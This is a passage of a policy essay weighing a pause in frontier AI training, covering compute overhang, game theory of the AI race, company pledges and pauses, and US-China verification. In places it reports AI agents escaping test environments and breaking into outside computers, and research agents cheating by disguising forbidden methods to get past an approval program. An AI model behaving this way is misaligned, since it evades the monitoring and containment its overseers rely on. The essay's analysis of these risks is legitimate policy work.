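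We can combine the two trends into *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If we use the lower figure for computing power, effective compute grows about 11-fold in a year and 1,400-fold in three. The table shows how much of this growth might arrive at once after a three-year halt in frontier training.

| During the three years | Jump in effective compute | Equivalent in normal progress |
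|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms improve as usual, and companies then spend as much as they would have without a pause | 1,400-fold | 3 years |
| Chips and algorithms improve as usual, but training budgets stay the same | 52-fold | 1.6 years |
| The same, but algorithms improve at half the usual pace | 11-fold | 1 year |

The scenario in the first row would be hard to bring about. Better chips account for only a factor of 2.3 over three years, so a company would also have to buy about 28 times as much chip time for a single training run as it did before the pause. In the other two rows, AI still jumps but ends up 1.4 to 2 years behind where it would have been without a pause.

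The answer varies greatly with the assumptions. A reader of *Against argument from overhang risk*, a LessWrong post drafted in August 2023, calculated a factor of 32,000 for a three-year pause, mainly by assuming that chips and algorithms would each improve 64-fold. At the rate Belrose uses, chips would take 15 years to improve that much.

The post's author expects a pause to reduce demand for everything that makes AI better, so that companies would invest less in designing and making chips and fewer people would enter the field. Anthropic spent only about a quarter of its computing budget on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, which suggests that a pause could reduce demand a lot. The reader replied that Nvidia also makes chips for video games and that people would use existing models more and more. Companies could also switch chips from serving customers to training soon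 after a pause ended. The stock of chips would probably still grow during a pause, but more slowly.

Better algorithms are harder to save up during a pause. Zach Stein-Perlman notes in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) that some improvements appear, or become worthwhile, only in large models. A very large training run also goes better if the company did one a tenth of the size the year before. These points are probably weaker now than in 2023, because AI agents do a growing share of the research and could keep testing ideas in small experiments during a pause. But if the rules only capped the size of training runs, companies could put each better algorithm into a new model straight away, so little unreleased progress would build up.

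Other technologies offer little support for the overhang argument. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by unusually fast growth. Only the land speed record came close. The Second World War interrupted record attempts while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. After a jet-powered car took the record in 1963, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it didn't quite get back to its old trend.

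AI Impacts suggests that overhang is rare partly because governments seldom lift a ban completely, and because investors and talented people move elsewhere while it is in place. For example, scientists halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. Strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt.

A reader of the AI Impacts blog reasonably objected that most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, while AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The search of several hundred graphs is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because a technology that was never paused can't show what happens after a pause. Still, the search found no good historical example of the jump critics fear.

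A sudden jump also requires the pause to end suddenly, and Stein-Perlman suggests raising the limit gradually instead. Suppose regulators freeze the size of training runs for three years, when it would otherwise have grown fourfold a year. The limit is then 1/64 of the size training runs would have reached. If regulators then let the limit rise fourfold a year, training runs grow at the old pace and never catch up with the old trend. If it rises eightfold a year, they catch up in six years.

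Belrose replies that even if a pause were phased out gradually, growth would be faster than it would have been without one. This is true only if regulators want companies to catch up eventually. She also doubts that politicians would follow a careful schedule, especially if countries outside the pause were gaining ground. This objection is harder to answer. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* disagreed with much of the essay but accepted that removing all limits at once would make a dangerous jump more likely.

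However, a jump would leave researchers less time than otherwise only if it were extremely fast. Many people who worry about overhang expect the final stretch before superintelligence, when models are most informative, to last only a couple of years anyway. *Against argument from overhang risk* points out that developers would have to use up the whole overhang within months, or perhaps a year, for researchers to lose much of that time. Building data centres and learning to train much larger models would probably take longer.

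A pause on large training runs could also change what people build, though there is little evidence about how. One commenter on the post thought that language models are comparatively safe because they do much of their reasoning in words people can read, and that blocking them might push researchers towards something harder to understand. But the same commenter thought researchers might instead turn existing language models into more useful agents, which would favour a pause.

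### Do safety researchers need stronger models?

Belrose's other main argument is that a pause would limit the feedback researchers get. To align a system, people have to observe how it behaves, choose a correction and check whether it worked. During a pause, they could do this only with existing models. Her evidence is the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, which she describes as an earlier "pause". Safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they worked on theory and toy problems. She thinks this work achieved very little and that some of it misled people for years.

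Language models then gave researchers something to test. One result was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers like the ones people preferred. Belrose feared that a pause would bring back the earlier period, and that plausible but false theories would become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

But researchers would keep their existing models during a pause, so it wouldn't return them to 2019. In 2023 the best of these was GPT-4, which Belrose thought was already so well aligned that she could hardly imagine it being much better, so a pause looked pointless to her. Stronger models have since caused problems that GPT-4 was too weak to cause, such as breaking into other organisations' computers while working as agents. That supports her view that researchers learn from new models, but it also means that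 a model's good behaviour is a poor guide to how its successors will behave. If each generation reveals new problems, there will always be a reason to build another, and eventually one may be too powerful to correct.

She was optimistic partly because she expected training to remove any secret plan to harm people, since such a plan does nothing to earn a model good ratings. Commenters replied that training also rewards planning, and that nobody could reliably tell apart a model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only in training.

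*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides better evidence about what researchers can do with existing models. In the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 acted as an automated safety researcher and tried to fix ten known failures, including deception and *sycophancy* (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel. They read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on several tests whose questions the agents never saw. The agents could not train the small model on a stronger one's answers, and the program rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

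For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on a test that the agents had not been targeting. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, and the agents beat the best human idea after about six hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because their result was the best of about 150 attempts, while the people had up to eight hours to propose an idea and couldn't improve it after seeing results.

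In a smaller experiment, the agent Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Opus 4.8 that was slightly more capable than Sonnet. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

None of this work needed a model stronger than the ones already available. If the rules of a pause allowed small training runs, companies could run thousands of these agents at about $4 an hour each, plus the cost of chips for their experiments. Belrose's argument is therefore weaker in 2026 than it was in 2023, when no model could do such research on its own.

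The results cover only failures that people already know how to measure, though. Chen and colleagues note that an agent has no target when a failure first appears in the most advanced models or was too minor in weaker ones for anyone to have written a test for it. Some failures may also appear only when an AI works for days, so each experiment on them would take far longer than half an hour. Researchers could therefore make a lot of progress on known problems during a pause and still be unprepared for the next generation of models.

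Developers might also be wrong about how much progress they had made. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that much alignment research depends on judgements that are hard to check. Automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe system, even if no AI had tried to sabotage the research.

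Chen and colleagues found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden method to get it past the program that approved its plans. The monitors caught these cases, and none affected the reported results. But the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and more capable ones might be better at it. A pause would give people more time to check the agents' work, but that would help only if they knew what to look for.

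### Is it better to save a pause for later?

If researchers learn most from models that are close to being dangerous, a year's pause should achieve more later than it would now. Bostrom's two-phase model, in which the best time to stop is just after AGI becomes possible, depends on this idea. He also warns that people may come to see an early pause as pointless and be less willing to stop when it matters. Stein-Perlman adds that people will later know more about what dangerous systems look like, and that governments may be more ready to act.

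In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, lists reasons why going fast now might be safer. One is that a developer with a limited lead can delay only for a limited time and might do best to save that delay for later. She finds this plausible but doesn't know of any analysis that settles the question.

A later pause is also less certain to happen. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's pause would lower the risk of catastrophe by 5% if it came now and by 30% if it came just before AGI. If people can pause only once, waiting is better if the chance of pausing later is above one in six. Someone who expects competition to be fiercest just before AGI, or who doubts that anyone will recognise when AGI is close, could reasonably put the chance below one in six.

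But people may be able to pause more than once. Grace thinks a one-year delay might lead to further delays, because public opinion can change quickly when new evidence keeps arriving, as it did at the start of the pandemic in February 2020.

Events since 2023 fit her view slightly better than the fear that early warnings use up people's patience. That year's open letter didn't bring about a pause, and no catastrophe followed, which is one way Bostrom thinks campaigners could lose credibility. Yet in 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier companies asked for the means to slow down, and some companies halted part of their training for weeks after agents escaped from tests. There hasn't been a long pause, so we don't know how people would react to one they had lived through and found useless.

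### Does living with weaker AI prepare people for stronger AI?

The public and governments learn from AI systems too. Bostrom worries that if AI leapt ahead after a pause, the world would have had no chance to get used to systems of intermediate strength. Grace acknowledges that steady progress could be safer because one group would find it harder to get far ahead of everyone else, and because people make better decisions when they have an accurate idea of what AI can do.

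The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence for this argument. People had warned about rogue AI agents for years, but Amodei changed his mind partly because of a real attack. If developers had jumped straight from the chatbots of 2023 to agents far stronger than today's, the first attack might have been much worse.

However, new models may arrive faster than institutions can learn from them. More than three years after GPT-4 appeared, the United States still had no law written for AI safety. A pause in training would leave existing models in use, giving legislators, schools and businesses longer to adapt to them. They would lose experience only with the intermediate models that a later jump skipped, so this objection adds little unless the overhang argument is right.

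It applies much more strongly to a pause that stops companies from releasing models but lets them keep training. The public would then see no change while the companies' private systems grew stronger. Stein-Perlman thinks that alarming demonstrations could make up for some of the lost experience, and that safety researchers could still learn from the unreleased models if companies gave them access.

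Bostrom points out that a pause would also prolong the time people face the dangers of existing AI without stronger systems that might help. For instance, criminals would keep finding new uses for existing models, while defenders would lack a stronger model that might find and fix software vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them.

But attackers would also get stronger models if there were no pause, and defenders could use existing ones during it. The dangers of existing AI would have to be severe to outweigh the benefit of a few years' safety research. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI is 10%, and each year of research cuts that risk by a twentieth. Three years of research would then lower it by about 1.4 percentage points. To cancel this, existing AI would have to add nearly half a percentage point of existential risk a year that stronger AI would have removed. That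 is several times the 0.1% a year that economists commonly assume for the risk of human extinction. The argument is more persuasive about fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, which existing AI already makes easier.

### What could people do with the time?

Grace thinks that a delay of even a year or two could be worth the effort, though some people consider that too short. An extra year adds eight billion person-years, which could be very valuable even if people used only a tiny part of that time well. Safety research and policy work would continue, and countries that can't cooperate today might have different leaders by then. She also thinks that when regulation or public distaste holds a technology back, the delay is often much longer than two years. Still, she only tentatively guesses that slowing AI down would be good.

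She adds that if people are heading for doom, it would be better to face it a few years later, because unexpected events might help. This makes sense for someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain. Someone who puts the risk at 10% has much more to lose from unexpected events, which could include a war or a less careful company taking the lead. For that person, the case for a delay has to rest on what people plan to do with it.

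In the incidents of 2026, AI agents under test got into outside organisations' computers. Developers could work on preventing such escapes during a pause, because the work requires neither a scientific breakthrough nor a stronger model. It is largely ordinary engineering, such as cutting off the network, limiting what each agent has permission to do and monitoring what it does. Developers knew these methods but hadn't applied them well enough for the agents they were testing. Fixing this should take months rather than decades, so the incidents are better evidence for a short pause than for a very long one.

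Someone who agrees with Belrose could reply that developers discovered how weak their safeguards were only because they had agents capable of getting past them. Learning this from an attack that does little damage is better than learning it from one that does a lot. But the lesson is useful only if developers have time to act on it before they test a more capable model, and they can get that time by holding back the next one.

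The incidents also make it riskier to rely entirely on a late pause like Bostrom's, which would require developers to contain a finished AGI. If they can't reliably contain the agents of 2026, they are unlikely to contain a much stronger system without better safeguards. They would have to build and test those safeguards before the system existed, even if the longest pause came afterwards.

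## Could a pause hold when companies and countries compete?

A company that stops training while it builds better safeguards gives its rivals time to catch up. So someone can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Governments face the same problem, and American politicians who oppose a pause usually mention China.

### The race as a game

Game theorists describe such situations with a table of payoffs. Suppose A and B are two companies or two countries, and each can stop or continue. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are made up, and higher is better.

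| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B would each rather that both stop than that both continue, because a race leaves little time for safety. But if B stops, A gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and nothing by stopping. So A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this situation, called the *prisoner's dilemma*, both continue and each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had stopped.

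The table assumes that both sides want a joint stop, which may be false. Someone who expects great benefits from AI and little danger would rather both sides continue than both stop, and no treaty could help, because it would offer an outcome they don't want. Trump may be one such person. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he calls superintelligence, his administration's name for AI in general, "almost completely good".

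The table also gives winning alone the highest payoff, but winning is worth less if the winner would probably lose control of its own AI. Suppose it is worth 2 instead of 4. A should now stop if B stops, and continue if B continues. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Both stopping and both continuing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. If A thinks B will stop with probability $p$, stopping is worth $3p$ to A and continuing is worth $2p + (1-p)$, so A should stop if $p$ is above one half. In her 2022 essay on slowing AI down, Katja Grace calls the extreme case, where whoever builds the system dies along with everyone else, a suicide race.

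Inspections can make stopping stable even if winning alone is still worth 4. Suppose that when A secretly continues, B finds out with probability $d$, early enough to resume before A gains anything. Cheating is then worth

$$4(1-d) + 1\cdot d = 4-3d$$

on average, and honestly stopping is worth 3. Cheating doesn't pay if $d$ is above one third, so inspectors needn't catch every cheat. But if winning alone were worth 10, they would have to catch 78% of them. People who believe that the winner takes everything will therefore demand much better inspections than people who expect a modest advantage.

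Inspections also make it less risky to trust a rival. In the stag hunt, a side that stops first will quickly start again if it can see its rival continuing, so it loses little. If inspections raised the payoff for stopping alone from 0 to 0.8, A should stop whenever it thinks the chance that B will stop is above one in six.

A joint pause is harder to hold when more players are involved. If five rivals each have a 90% chance of keeping a promise to pause, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five keep it is 59%.

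### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy in which it promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped this promise.

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was the prisoner's dilemma. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe. The least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors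 are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons in a blog post. Governments had done less about AI safety than it had hoped, and some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. For example, the research organisation RAND thinks that nobody can currently protect a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

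Anthropic had also found it hard to tell when a model crossed one of its danger thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. This is a problem for any scheme that makes a pause depend on test results, because each company could honestly interpret an unclear result in a way that lets it continue.

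The old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. They add that the promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They conclude that it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it would break.

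But Williams and Freund also think that a real pause by Anthropic could have been a credible warning and might have moved others to act. The payoff table shows stopping alone as a pure loss, but a company that gives up money to stop also gives its rivals and the government a reason to take the danger seriously. Williams and Freund worry that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will now weaken their own.

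The February policy still required Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first was if it had a highly capable model and a clear lead over everyone else. The second was if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic would delay until it was at least as safe as they were.

That is a sensible way to play a stag hunt. However, if every company adopted the same rule, each could wait for evidence from the others and none would stop. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether either situation applies. So its rule would work much better if somebody could check what the companies were doing. (By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.)

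### What happened when companies did stop?

Within months of dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused some of its work anyway, and so did OpenAI, after the incidents in which AI agents got into other organisations' computers. The pauses mostly affected *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in this kind of training for its latest models intended for release. The company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It also slowed the release of its Astra model because the model might be extremely good at hacking. This may have been the first time a leading company promised to slow one of its own models for that reason, according to Axios'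 *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a pause of several weeks in the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for unreleased models. Nolan (2026) describes it as a pause in training unreleased models, but Anthropic's own account covers only certain training environments and some tests of hacking ability. In September, after another escape, OpenAI again stopped training, for 11 days according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

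| Company | What stopped | For how long | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller runs, other research and customer products continued |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |
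| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training environments for unreleased models, and outside tests of hacking ability | Several weeks for the training | Most reinforcement learning and the tests had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Both resumed on 1 October |

These halts show that a leading company can stop some work despite competition. OpenAI says the new security standards were very costly and delayed its research. However, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) confirms that work on customer products continued, so the company didn't have to stop selling.

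Pauses like Anthropic's are weak evidence that a company would pause for the sake of the world. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sealed environments in which models run. A company needs these things whatever its rivals do, because an agent that breaks out could attack the company itself or expose it to lawsuits. Stopping was therefore better for the company than continuing, even if its rivals continued, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. A pause would be harder to sustain if the danger fell mostly on outsiders and took a year to study.

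There is also little sign that one company stopped because another had. Nolan describes Anthropic as the second leading lab to reveal a pause, but Anthropic was responding to its own incidents. Neither company made its halt conditional on what its competitors did. A rival can't gain much in 11 days or two weeks, so the halts hardly tested whether a careful company falls behind. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced on 30 November, is a better test because Amodei presented it as part of a plan to slow frontier AI development, but its effects aren't known yet.

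The new safeguards may matter more to competition than the halts did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. On a fixed computing budget, this leaves about a sixth less for the work itself. A company that skipped monitoring would have an advantage for as long as its competitors kept doing it, which is a good argument for requiring every developer to monitor.

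Outsiders also had little say in when the halts ended. Before resuming in October, OpenAI had its own agents attack its defences. The agents found ways to escape and reach the live internet, and the company says it fixed the flaws they used. In a separate review, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The two groups had not verified the repairs when they reported in late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

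Anthropic distinguishes between one company choosing safety over speed and slowing the whole field. It says slowing the field requires coordination between companies and governments, and it wants a lawful, verifiable way to do this as soon as possible. Anthropic dropped its own pledge because it couldn't rely on other companies, and the inspections it is asking for would make such a pledge easier to keep.

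### Would China overtake the United States?

*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump repeated in November that "whoever wins SI wins". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States must stay ahead because strong American models are the best defence against dangerous Chinese ones. Bessent blamed Chinese models for any AI-based attack that people see. This is wrong, since OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

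How long a country could safely pause depends on its lead. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. If the lead is seven months and China keeps its pace, a three-month American pause would leave the United States four months ahead, and a one-year pause would leave it five months behind.

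These estimates compare models on published tests. Chinese developers may do better on the tests than in real work, and American companies often have stronger models that they haven't released, so the true gap could be larger. China's progress might also slow during an American pause, because its developers learn from American models and research. But once they reached the frontier, they might keep advancing without anyone to learn from, as American companies do now.

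The gap is probably wider in chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says China is probably many years behind in making its own. He has a political reason to say so, but if he is right, the United States would keep its advantage in computing power through a pause of a few months. So even if the United States paused alone, the objection about China would be much stronger against a long pause than a short one.

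Freely downloadable models make a pause harder to maintain. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can copy and run, trailed the best models of any kind by only about three months. This figure isn't directly comparable with the seven months for China, because it covers open models from every country and a different period. If developers of open models ignored a pause, they would soon offer whatever the paused companies were holding back. Even if they obeyed it, nobody could recall the copies already downloaded, and people could keep improving them with small amounts of extra training.

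### Military work, relocation and secret projects

Governments would be tempted to exempt their armed forces from a pause. In September Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its enemies.

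A pause in frontier training would largely survive an exemption for using existing models in weapons, but not an exemption for training new military models, because a general model trained for an army can also write software, do research and help to build the next model. Countries couldn't tell a military training run from a commercial one by looking at the chips. If one country exempted its army, its rival would have to assume that the army was still developing frontier models.

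Companies could also move to a country outside the agreement. They can move staff within weeks, but a frontier data centre needs many thousands of scarce chips and as much electricity as a city, so relocating one would take much longer. Renting computing power abroad is easier. In November the American government tightened its rules on advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, so it evidently doesn't believe that controlling where chips are sold is enough. A pause would need similar rules about who uses the chips.

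A government could sign a treaty and cheat. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, then secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme. Frontier training runs are so large that, at least for now, they are easier to notice than a germ laboratory, which can look like a vaccine factory.

### How could countries check?

*An International Agreement*, a paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs, and require monitoring of runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. They would declare any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about half a million dollars in all, and move such clusters to facilities that inspectors could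 monitor. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards. Few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so inspectors would have only a few places to watch.

How easily inspectors could find a training run depends on its size. An H100 can perform roughly $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second during training. Sixteen would need about five years to reach the limit of $10^{24}$ operations. A thousand would need about a month, and they use little more electricity than a large office building, so satellite images probably wouldn't reveal them. A run a hundred times the limit would take about 100,000 chips for a month and use as much power as a small city.

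Inspectors would therefore be much more likely to catch a project far over the limit than one that barely exceeds it. This helps the treaty, because the bigger project is also the one that could give a decisive advantage. To find smaller projects, inspectors would depend on records of who bought chips, whistleblowers and spies. Large stocks of chips from before the treaty would be the hardest to account for, and any country that made its own chips could hide some from the start.

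Inspectors would also have to know what declared chips are doing. They could confirm fairly easily that a data centre is switched off, because its power consumption falls, but it is harder to confirm that a busy one is only serving customers. Inspectors could examine its records and repeat a sample of its calculations, but companies would worry about trade secrets and governments about espionage. A complete halt to the largest centres is therefore easier to verify than a limit on what they may do, though it means giving up much more.

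The greater difficulty is that as algorithms improve, the same result takes less computing power. GPT-4 probably took about 20 times as many operations as the treaty would allow. But if the computing power needed has continued to halve every eight months, a training run at the treaty's limit could already produce a model at least as good.

To keep a given level of ability out of reach, regulators would have to halve the limit every eight months too. After five years, it would be so low that 16 H100s, which nobody has to declare, could reach it in ten days. If a treaty slowed algorithmic progress to half its usual pace, the same chips would need about four and a half months. These estimates could be too pessimistic, since some improvements help only in large training runs. They also don't account for better chips, which would make the limit even easier to reach.

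The treaty's designers therefore also want to restrict research into more efficient training. But inspectors would find this research harder to track than chips, because a handful of people with a small cluster can test a new algorithm. Published results also can't be withdrawn. Limits on computing power could probably support a pause of several years. A prohibition lasting decades, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares want, would depend more and more on policing research.

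### What have the United States and China agreed?

No treaty of this kind is publicly known to be under negotiation. The United States and China agreed in late September 2026 to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

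Bessent set out the American aims before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and creating a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.

After the meeting, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding about decisions to use nuclear weapons in 2024. The new agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans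 Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

This agreement covers how armies use AI and doesn't limit what anyone may build. It would also be almost impossible to verify, because an inspector can't tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or just pressed a button. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition, and the American government tightened its chip restrictions three days before the meeting.

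Trump went a little further, Frudd reports, saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but not if the regulations would destroy trillions of dollars of value. This position is compatible with shared standards for testing or containing agents, but hardly with a pause.

Still, the less ambitious parts of the dialogue could help with a later pause. Countries that tell each other about serious incidents learn what the other side considers dangerous, and countries that test models in similar ways could agree on which results should stop a training run. The experts who would have to negotiate a treaty would also get to know each other. By the end of November, the dialogue had not produced any of these benefits.

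### Does believing in the race create it?

In the stag hunt, two governments that both want to stop will continue if each thinks the other is unlikely to stop. Each then sees the other continuing and concludes that its prediction was right. When an official says that the winner takes everything, foreign governments that hear it have less reason to expect restraint.

A mistaken belief that a rival is ahead has helped start an arms race before. Around 1960, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Their fear had other causes besides error, such as Soviet boasting. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful, but the United States went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own forces in the following years.

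American chip controls may be having a similar effect. They slow Chinese developers but also give China a strong reason to make its own chips. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of the American chips they are still allowed to buy because they are trying to build their own supply. If they succeed, the United States will lose an advantage, and inspectors will lose one of their best ways to track the world's computing power.

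But the race is also real. AI companies compete for customers and investors, and would do so if nobody had ever mentioned China. Armies want better weapons. A government that stopped believing in the race could be wrong, and the payoff table shows what it would lose. It would do better to test the belief at low risk. If both countries tried Bostrom's idea of a joint halt with inspections for just one month, a country that cheated would gain a lead of about a month. Each government would learn whether the other keeps its word before risking a year-long halt.

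## Could a pause become permanent or concentrate power?

A month-long joint halt would end on a known date unless both governments renewed it. Critics worry that the governments would keep renewing it for decades, and that the world would miss out on the benefits of advanced AI without anyone having decided to give them up. Over that time, the public might come to regard superintelligence much as it regards human cloning, so that any politician who proposed lifting the ban would look reckless.

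### Why might a pause never end?

Bostrom describes two ways in which people might keep extending a pause. In one, they act like a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. People often care far more about what is about to happen than about what will happen later, which is called *hyperbolic discounting*. Suppose the danger of launching superintelligence counts as a loss of 10 on the day and the later benefits count as a gain of 15, and that people give only half weight to anything that isn't immediate. Launching today is worth 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 to them, while launching next year is worth 7.5 − 5 = 2.5. They sincerely plan to launch next year, but when next year comes they make the same calculation and wait again.

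A pause could also drag on without anyone being inconsistent, if younger people kept replacing leaders before they became very old or sick. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 20% and falls by 5% a year. Bostrom's basic formula implies that the average person alive today should want an immediate launch. But a healthy 50-year-old, with a yearly risk of death of about 0.3%, should want to wait until the probability of catastrophe is about 4%, which would take 30 years. A single 50-year-old leader would become less willing to wait with age, but a series of 50-year-old leaders would wait the full 30 years.

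In this example the pause is very long but not permanent, because safety research keeps lowering the risk. The example also doesn't describe the two leaders best placed to agree on a pause, since Trump is 80 and Xi is 73.

Bostrom concedes that competition would probably prevent endless delay. He worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing. His concession considerably limits the argument that a pause could become permanent. A critic who thinks a treaty has a 70% chance of collapsing within a few years can give it at most a 30% chance of lasting forever.

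### What happened to earlier pauses?

Governments and scientists have halted several technologies or kinds of research that frightened people.

| Restriction | Scope | Intended length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Some experiments, worldwide and voluntary | Until a conference had met | Ended in 1975; guidelines followed in 1976 |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | New American federal funding for work on three kinds of virus | Under a year | Ended in 2017; a stricter rule came in 2026 |
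| German nuclear power, 2011 | The oldest reactors | Three months | The last reactor closed in 2023 |
| Human cloning in California, 1997 | Cloning to create a child | Five years | Permanent since 2002 |
| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Until it was safe and society broadly agreed | Continues, with one known violation |

**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues asked other scientists to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different species. Time's *Doomsday* says these experiments involved animal tumour viruses, or could make bacteria more toxic or more drug-resistant. Scientists everywhere complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided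 that the work should resume under strict rules.

The rules matched precautions to the danger of each experiment. The safest work needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while the most dangerous needed airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. For some experiments, scientists had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated that the dangers were small. Legislators proposed laws but passed none.

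Berg (2004) explains in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* why this worked. The scientists had raised the alarm themselves, they acted before a determined opposition formed, and they wanted the research to continue. He thinks the same method would fail for gene therapy that alters inherited DNA, because money and deeply held religious and ethical views are involved. AI resembles both cases. Many of the people asking for a slowdown build AI and want to keep building it, but they have enormous sums at stake, and some of their opponents never want superintelligence to be built.

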